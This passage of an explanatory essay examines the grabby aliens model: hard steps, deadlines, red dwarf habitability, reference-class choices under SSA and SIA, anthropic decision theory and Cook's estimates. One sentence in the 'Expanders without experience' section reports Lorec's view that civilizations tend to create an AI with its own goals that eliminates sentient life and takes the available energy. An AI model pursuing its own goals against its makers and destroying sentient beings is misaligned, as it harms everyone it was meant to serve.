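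Sampling from all civilizations throughout the argument would change the estimate of n, the number of hard steps. In a simple example from Cook, half of all planets last 5 billion years and half last 100 billion, and we appear on a short-lived planet after 4.5 billion years. If we sample only from civilizations on short-lived planets, this observation favours six hard steps over one by about 3.5 to 1, because civilizations tend to appear late when there are many steps. If we sample from civilizations on all planets, it favours one step over six by about 860,000 to 1, because with six steps almost every civilization would be on a long-lived planet. Humanity looks extremely early only if there are many hard steps and some planets last very long, and when we sample from all planets, our own position is strong evidence against that combination.

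The paper's reasoning can still be consistent. If we sample from all civilizations, the probability of our situation is the chance of being on a short-lived planet multiplied by the chance of appearing when we did on such a planet. Hanson and colleagues use our timing to estimate n. They then treat the tiny chance of being on a short-lived planet as a puzzle and propose grabby civilizations as the solution. This is legitimate if a deadline makes short-lived planets typical.

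### How much a deadline explains

Hanson replies in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook's example has no deadline, so it only repeats the paper's point that without a deadline there must be either few hard steps or short planet lifetimes.

Hanson distinguishes two ways in which our being on a short-lived planet favours a low limit on planet lifetimes. First, a lower limit leaves fewer planets that we could have been on, so each hundredfold reduction in the limit makes ours ten times more probable. The second effect is much stronger and comes from the hard-steps rule. A planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization if that requires one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if it requires two. Hanson thinks a deadline cancels this second effect, because the extra time on long-lived planets comes after the deadline.

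Hanson also objects that Cook's priors favour short planet lifetimes. Their median limit is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion. Cook also tried a prior with a median of 500 billion years, but the median still fell to 7 billion after updating. Hanson points out that 60% of the updated probability was on scenarios with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, which is too few to create a deadline.

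In a further reply, Cook conceded that the priors had neglected other reasons to expect more than three hard steps, but argued that a deadline cancels only part of the stronger effect. One comparison assumed seven hard steps with typical waiting times of 1,000 billion years. If planets can last up to 1,000 billion years, about 5,200 grabby civilizations exist by the time the universe is 20 billion years old, enough to create a deadline. The likelihood of our situation is then about 10<sup>−24</sup>. If planets last at most 10 billion years, the expected number of grabby civilizations is only 0.4, so there is no deadline, yet the likelihood is 10<sup>−20</sup>, 10,000 times higher. A similar comparison in Cook's full model, with five hard steps, favoured short planet lifetimes by about 2,000 to 1.

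A deadline doesn't fully cancel the effect because some long-lived planets formed before Earth. Suppose the universe became habitable at 5 billion years old and the deadline falls at 20 billion. A long-lived planet could then have 15 billion years to complete the hard steps, compared with 5 billion for a planet like Earth. If there are n hard steps, the long-lived planet is 3<sup>n</sup> times as likely to complete them.

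Both have a point. In the example with equal numbers of short- and long-lived planets, if there are six hard steps and no deadline, about one civilization in 64 million arises on a short-lived planet. A deadline that limits the long-lived planets to 15 billion years raises this to one in 730. The deadline makes our situation about 88,000 times more probable, as Hanson says, but we would still be unusual unless the long-lived planets were barren.

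Inferring that grabby civilizations exist therefore requires strong independent evidence that long-lived planets can support advanced life. If our situation favours short lifetimes by 10,000 to 1, you would have to start out 99.99% confident in long lifetimes to end up at even odds.

The choice of reference class determines whether we count civilizations on long-lived planets when we judge how early we are. Whether such civilizations could exist is a factual question. If no planet can support advanced life for much longer than Earth, Cook's two classes are nearly identical, so it hardly matters which we use.

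### Can red dwarfs support advanced life?

Red dwarfs, or M dwarfs, make up about three quarters of all stars. *High-CO2 Climates and Observables in the Outer Habitable Zone* (2026) lists several threats to life on their planets, including strong X-rays, severe water loss while the star is young, and flares that can strip away the atmosphere. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) also describes atmospheric loss as a threat, because red dwarfs emit intense X-ray and ultraviolet radiation for longer than stars like the Sun.

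Too little usable light may also delay complex life on planets around red dwarfs. In *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life*, Soliz and Welsh (2026) imagine the young Earth orbiting TRAPPIST-1, a very cool red dwarf. It would receive about 0.9% as much of the light that drives oxygen-producing photosynthesis as it did from the Sun. If oxygen production were proportional to this light, oxygen would take about 63 billion years to build up in the atmosphere, and an equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, when complex animals diversified on Earth, would take 235 billion. Allowing for microbes adapted to dim, redder light reduces these times to 1–5 billion and 4–13 billion years.

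Soliz and Welsh still conclude that oxygen would never reach significant levels, because bacteria that photosynthesize without producing oxygen could use 22 times as many photons and would probably dominate. Without this competition, a slow buildup of oxygen would not rule out complex life. Stars this small shine for trillions of years, so even a delay of 235 billion years would leave plenty of time if the planet stayed habitable.

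*Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the same system, finding that TRAPPIST-1's ultraviolet light changes atmospheric chemistry in a way that helps oxygen accumulate. Earth took about 4 billion years to build up enough oxygen to make oxygen-based respiration worthwhile, but a planet orbiting such a star might reach that level much sooner after oxygen-producing photosynthesis begins. The result concerns only atmospheric chemistry, so Soliz and Welsh's doubt about whether that kind of photosynthesis would flourish there remains.

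*Solar Hegemony* (Kipping 2025) reports what looks like much stronger evidence against red dwarfs hosting observers. Using a simulation of a million stars, Kipping finds a Bayes factor of about 1,600 against the hypothesis that we live this early, and around a Sun-like star, by luck. The most conservative analysis implies that stars below about a third of the Sun's mass do not produce observers. But Kipping infers this from our own date and star by assuming that we are typical observers. Hanson and colleagues explain the same facts with a deadline, which Kipping's model leaves out. The result is therefore not independent evidence about red dwarfs, and using it to settle the dispute would count our earliness twice.

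In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson grants that small stars may be unable to host life for long, but calls this "far from obvious" because ocean worlds are common and seem to avoid most of the problems. The 2021 paper also points out that red dwarfs would have to be almost entirely lifeless, rather than just much less hospitable than the Sun, for humanity not to look early. If life must pass several hard steps, the long lives of these stars outweigh even a large disadvantage.

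Even if red dwarfs are poor hosts for life, orange dwarfs (K dwarfs) live for 15 to 30 billion years and may be better hosts than the Sun. If their planets stay habitable for most of that time, humanity is still among roughly the first tenth of civilizations. However, a planet may become uninhabitable long before its star dies. Kipping cites geological estimates that Earth-like planets remain suitable for observers for only about 5 to 10 billion years. If that is right, the most extreme estimates of how early humanity is no longer hold, even if red dwarfs are good hosts for life. The inference to grabby civilizations seems to require near-certainty about long-lived planets, and the evidence falls far short of that.

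### What remains without the earliness inference

If we reject the assumption that humanity's rank is a random draw, we can no longer use the model to estimate when grabby civilizations arise or when we might see or meet them. Humanity's date also gives us no reason to think that they exist. We can still use the model to work out what to expect if they do. If they are common enough to fill the universe, the empty sky implies that they expand very fast or that we can't recognize the regions they control.

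The model also implies that anyone who thinks civilizations like ours have a good chance of becoming grabby should expect searches for alien signals in our galaxy to fail. Suppose grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones that last a million years. With an exponent of six, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect at least one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. We should expect one to be active there now only if the ratio exceeds 10 million. Both thresholds are higher if grabby civilizations are rarer than the model assumes.

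## Whether the members of grabby civilizations should be counted

A deadline makes humanity's date look typical because it removes the civilizations that would have arisen later. But the grabby civilizations that impose the deadline would occupy most of the universe for a very long time, so their members could vastly outnumber the observers on planets where intelligent life arose independently. If those members belong in the reference class, nearly all observers live later than we do, and humanity looks even earlier than it would without a deadline.

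### How earliness can count against grabby civilizations

Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, begin by writing out the earliness argument as a comparison of probabilities. Suppose that n civilizations ever arise if grabby ones fill the universe, and that a much larger number, N, arise if they do not. Call a civilization early if it is among the first n. If each civilization counts once, SSA gives:

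P(early | grabby) = 1

P(early | no deadline) = n/N

Our earliness therefore favours the grabby hypothesis by a factor of N/n.

Friederich and Wenmackers then repeat the calculation for someone who doesn't yet know whether they belong to a grabby civilization. If the hypothesis is true, that person should expect to belong to one and to live far later than we do. So finding ourselves early and outside any grabby civilization is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

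A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Two worlds are equally likely at the outset, and 100 civilizations of equal size arise early in each. In the no-deadline world, another 9,900 arise later, for a total of 10,000. In the grabby world, no more arise, but the grabby civilizations eventually have as many members as a million ordinary civilizations.

| Rule and reference class | Share in our position, grabby world | Share in our position, no-deadline world | Odds for the grabby world |
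|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, independently arising civilizations | 100 in 100 | 100 in 10,000 | 100 to 1 |
| SSA, everyone | 100 in 1,000,100 | 100 in 10,000 | about 1 to 100 |
| SSA, early civilizations only | 100 in 100 | 100 in 100 | even |
| SIA | 100 civilizations (a count, not a share) | 100 civilizations | even |

The probability of the grabby world is 99%, 1% or 50%, even though the worlds and the evidence are the same in every row. If everyone counts, the break-even point is a grabby population equal to 9,900 civilizations. Each grabby civilization in the model eventually controls at least 100,000 galaxies, so the actual grabby population should be far larger unless they produce very few observers.

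Friederich and Wenmackers argue that if our earliness were enough to establish the grabby aliens hypothesis when grabby observers are left out, it would also be enough to refute the hypothesis when those observers are counted. They do not use this calculation to show that grabby civilizations are unlikely.

### Where to draw the line

*A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), another version of the paper that introduced the model, stipulates that no grabby civilization originates inside another's territory. The list of civilizations from which humanity is supposed to be a random draw therefore excludes settlers. Such a list suits a study of when civilizations originate, but that doesn't explain why we should reason as if we had been drawn from it.

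In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) argues that any rule for excluding grabby observers would also exclude the natives of red dwarf planets. If we leave out grabby observers because we know we are not among them, we can leave out red dwarf natives for the same reason, and then humanity no longer looks early. Barta also describes a class of everyone who lives around a yellow star, whether native or settler. This class excludes red dwarf natives but includes many grabby observers, so we are early in it.

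A reference class can exclude settlers and still include red dwarf natives. One example is the class of observers who live on the planet where their species evolved. But a defender of that class has to explain why living there matters when the type of star and the date do not. Similarity to us doesn't explain it, because by the model's estimate grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, so some of their members share our cosmic date, whereas a red dwarf native a trillion years from now would not. We also can't choose a class just because it makes our position least surprising, since that would be the class of observers with exactly our evidence, which leaves no earliness to explain.

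Someone might instead restrict the reference class to humans. If humans rarely survive past the present stage, it is no surprise that a human lives now, whatever aliens do later. In *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, Lorec asks why the class should include only *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals seem to belong too, and if they count, it is hard to exclude other intelligent species, including those that would fill a grabby universe.

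One commenter on Lorec's post rejects random sampling altogether, arguing that a person is the child of particular parents and could not have lived in another era. Lorec replies that calling the sampling random only expresses our ignorance of how we came to be the observers we are. If the commenter is right, our earliness supports neither side, because both of Friederich and Wenmackers' calculations treat our position as randomly sampled.

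### Expanders without experience

Grabby civilizations could impose a deadline without adding to the reference class if their members had no experiences. Lorec thinks most civilizations accidentally create an AI with its own goals early in their history, and the AI then eliminates sentience and keeps the available energy for itself. If so, most sentient beings would live in young civilizations, as we do.

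Barta also considers whether expanders might be biological species that have lost consciousness, whether a civilization might merge into a single mind and so count as one observer, and whether civilizations might stay at home and send out automated probes. Barta finds none of these possibilities appealing, and points out that even a very low rate of reproduction would produce an enormous population across so much space.

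Experience would also have to disappear almost as soon as expansion began. In the invented example, each of the 100 civilizations reaches the break-even point once it has produced 99 times as many sentient observers during its expansion as it had produced before expanding. Settling a hundred planets like its own would be enough.

Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that grabby civilizations, if they exist, have no experiences. Under SSA with every sentient observer in the reference class, our earliness then favours the grabby world by about 10 to 1. But nearly all of that support goes to the version in which the expanders have no experiences. Given a grabby world, the probability of that version rises from 10% to 99.9%.

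So this defence supports the inference only if we are willing to conclude, solely from when we exist, that a universe full of expanders would contain almost no experience. That conclusion is as presumptuous as any in the Doomsday argument. Under SIA the figure stays at 10%, because 100 civilizations are in our position either way.

### Objections that do not depend on the class

Friederich and Wenmackers have three further objections, which would apply even if everyone agreed on a reference class. One is that the takeover of our region lies in the future, so it cannot have caused us to appear early. If explanations must be causal, then grabby civilizations do not explain when we appeared. Friederich and Wenmackers accept that a defender can avoid this objection by putting the argument in terms of probability, since a hypothesis can make an observation more likely without causing it. The objection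 rules out some ways of stating the argument but does little to weaken it.

Another objection is that the hypothesis combines at least five assumptions: the four properties that define a grabby civilization, and a rate of appearance that follows a power law. If each assumption were independent and 50% likely, the hypothesis would have a prior probability of about 3%. Evidence that favoured it by 100 to 1 would still raise that probability to 76%, so a low prior undermines the inference only if at least one assumption is close to impossible.

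Friederich and Wenmackers suggest several ways that could be so. Nobody has demonstrated interstellar travel, and some technology might destroy every civilization that discovers it. Rapid expansion and long survival might also be incompatible, if aggressive civilizations destroy themselves before they can spread. However, the obstacle has to be insurmountable. If it is merely difficult, it is another step on the way to becoming grabby, and the few civilizations that pass it would still come to dominate.

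They also argue that expanders might avoid visible changes to coexist with others they meet. This matters less for the deadline, which requires only that new civilizations cannot arise. It would matter if quiet expanders also let new civilizations develop in their territory, which Friederich and Wenmackers think is possible.

The objection about background evidence is the most serious of the three. It adapts a criticism that the philosopher Dennis Dieks made of the Doomsday argument. To compare how probable our earliness is on each hypothesis, we must imagine knowing which stars will ever have habitable planets, when and for how long, but not knowing our own place in that history. If we include our date in the background evidence, our earliness is certain on either hypothesis, so it favours neither.

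No one has ever been in that state of knowledge. The person in Bostrom's coin example spends time in the dark, but astronomers did not work out the future of habitable planets before learning the age of the universe. It is therefore unclear which prior probabilities to use. Friederich and Wenmackers see no reason why these priors could not favour a universe without grabby civilizations by many orders of magnitude.

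In the invented example, a prior of 100 to 1 for the no-deadline world would exactly cancel the shift towards the grabby world. SIA gives that prior, because someone who doesn't know their date could be in any of 10,000 independently arising civilizations in the no-deadline world but only 100 in the grabby world. Someone who finds even odds natural may already be taking our date into account.

### Bets between civilizations

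The coauthor who defended counting each civilization once also hoped to settle such problems with repeated bets. In the coin example, where heads creates two people and tails creates one, suppose everyone bets on heads and all winnings go into one pot. Over many repetitions, the fair odds are 2 to 1 in favor of heads, as under SIA.

The same method does not favour grabby civilizations in the invented example. If every early civilization bets that it lives in the grabby world, and the two worlds occur equally often, 100 bets win for every 100 that lose, so the fair odds are even.

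The 100 to 1 result returns only if the organizers divide a fixed total stake among all the independently arising civilizations in each world, so that an early civilization has a hundredth as much at stake in the no-deadline world. If they divide the stake among everyone, including the members of grabby civilizations, the odds become about 1 to 100. The rule for dividing the stake therefore has the same effect on the odds as the choice of reference class, and it still needs to be justified.

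The coauthor also imagines an intergalactic council, made up only of grabby civilizations, that sends its members back to one another's starting points to bet again. The council could reward good estimates of the distance between these civilizations, but it could not test whether they exist, because a civilization alone in the universe would have no council to join.

### Different questions and different values

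Tristan Cook remarks in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* that changing the reference class in effect changes the question, an idea Stuart Armstrong has also developed. An outsider might want to find out which of the two invented worlds is real. If they pick an independently arising civilization at random and it is early, the odds are 100 to 1 for the grabby world. If they pick a random observer from the whole population and that observer is in our position, the odds are about 100 to 1 against the grabby world. If they look only among early civilizations, they learn nothing about which world is real.

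These answers do not contradict one another, because the outsider used a different procedure each time. But nobody selected us by any of these procedures. Lacki argues that the Doomsday argument can work for an external observer and still fail when people apply it to themselves. He also argues that we cannot use our own position to constrain alien civilizations.

When a civilization is deciding what to expect, the most useful thing to consider seems to be how often civilizations in its position live in a grabby world. In the example, they do half the time. A defender of SSA could reply that this assumes the SIA way of counting, but would still need to explain why we should care about the outcome of a draw that never took place.

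Anthropic decision theory, which Armstrong proposed in 2011, replaces the question of what probabilities to assign with the question of what to do. Observers with the same evidence will make the same choice, so each should choose as if deciding for all of them. How much weight to give a possible world then depends partly on what the observers value.

Suppose a choice affects the welfare of each early civilization by the same amount in both invented worlds. A total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of welfare, gives the worlds equal weight. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per person, divides by the population and gives the no-deadline world about 100 times as much weight as the grabby world. If the average covers only people in independently arising civilizations, the grabby world gets 100 times as much weight instead.

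The same three sets of odds appear again, but they now reflect a choice about whose welfare matters. This answers Neal's complaint about letting an ethical judgement affect our beliefs, because the judgement now affects only our decisions. The drawback is that we cannot use the theory to determine whether grabby civilizations exist.

### Cook's estimates

Cook compares these approaches in one model, using three priors for the number of hard steps. The "bullish" prior favours few steps and therefore more civilizations, the "bearish" prior favours many steps, and the "balanced" prior is between them. The table shows the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, given our date, Earth's habitable lifetime and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. For anthropic decision theory, the figures show how much weight to give that possibility when acting.

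| Approach | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, civilizations that are not yet grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

Including the members of grabby civilizations raises the balanced figure only from 85% to 89%. In the invented example, including them changed the odds by a factor of about 10,000, because only one of the two worlds contained expanders. In Cook's model, at least 1% of civilizations become grabby in every possible world, and the count covers a region much larger than the observable universe. Every world therefore has expanders somewhere, and they make up most of the class, even if most regions the size of our observable universe are empty. If we add a million civilizations'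 worth of expanders to the no-deadline world in the invented example, counting everyone leaves the odds almost even there too.

Hanson complains in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that these priors exclude worlds with a great many quiet civilizations for every grabby one. Those worlds are the most similar to the invented no-deadline world, so the small gap between 85% and 89% does not show that the choice of reference class rarely matters.

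The narrow class also supports the existence of grabby civilizations much less strongly in Cook's model than in the invented example. The model favours short planet lifetimes, so few civilizations would appear late enough for a deadline to remove them. We are then about as typical of a lonely universe as of a crowded one, and the result depends mainly on the prior and on the observation that the sky is empty. Cook's balanced prior gives about 50% to sparse worlds, which average less than one civilization per observable universe. It gives another 26% to worlds in which light from grabby civilizations would already have reached everywhere, and the empty sky rules these out. Removing them raises the share of sparse worlds to about 68% before anyone chooses a reference class.

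SIA gives such a different answer because crowded worlds contain more civilizations in our position. In the invented example, the two worlds were equally likely under SIA only because each contained 100 early civilizations.

The SSA figures depend much more on how long planets stay habitable. With Cook's alternative prior, whose median is 500 billion years, the probability of being alone falls from 85% to 58% for the narrow class. Cook also tries broad priors on every parameter, with a maximum lifetime of at least 30 billion years. The probability is then 59%. It falls to 40% if we assume only that we are not inside grabby territory and allow that we might have missed distant grabby civilizations. Cook concludes that someone certain that long-lived planets can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations under SSA. Only the 40% figure supports this, so the conclusion also depends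 on how confident we are that no grabby civilizations are visible.
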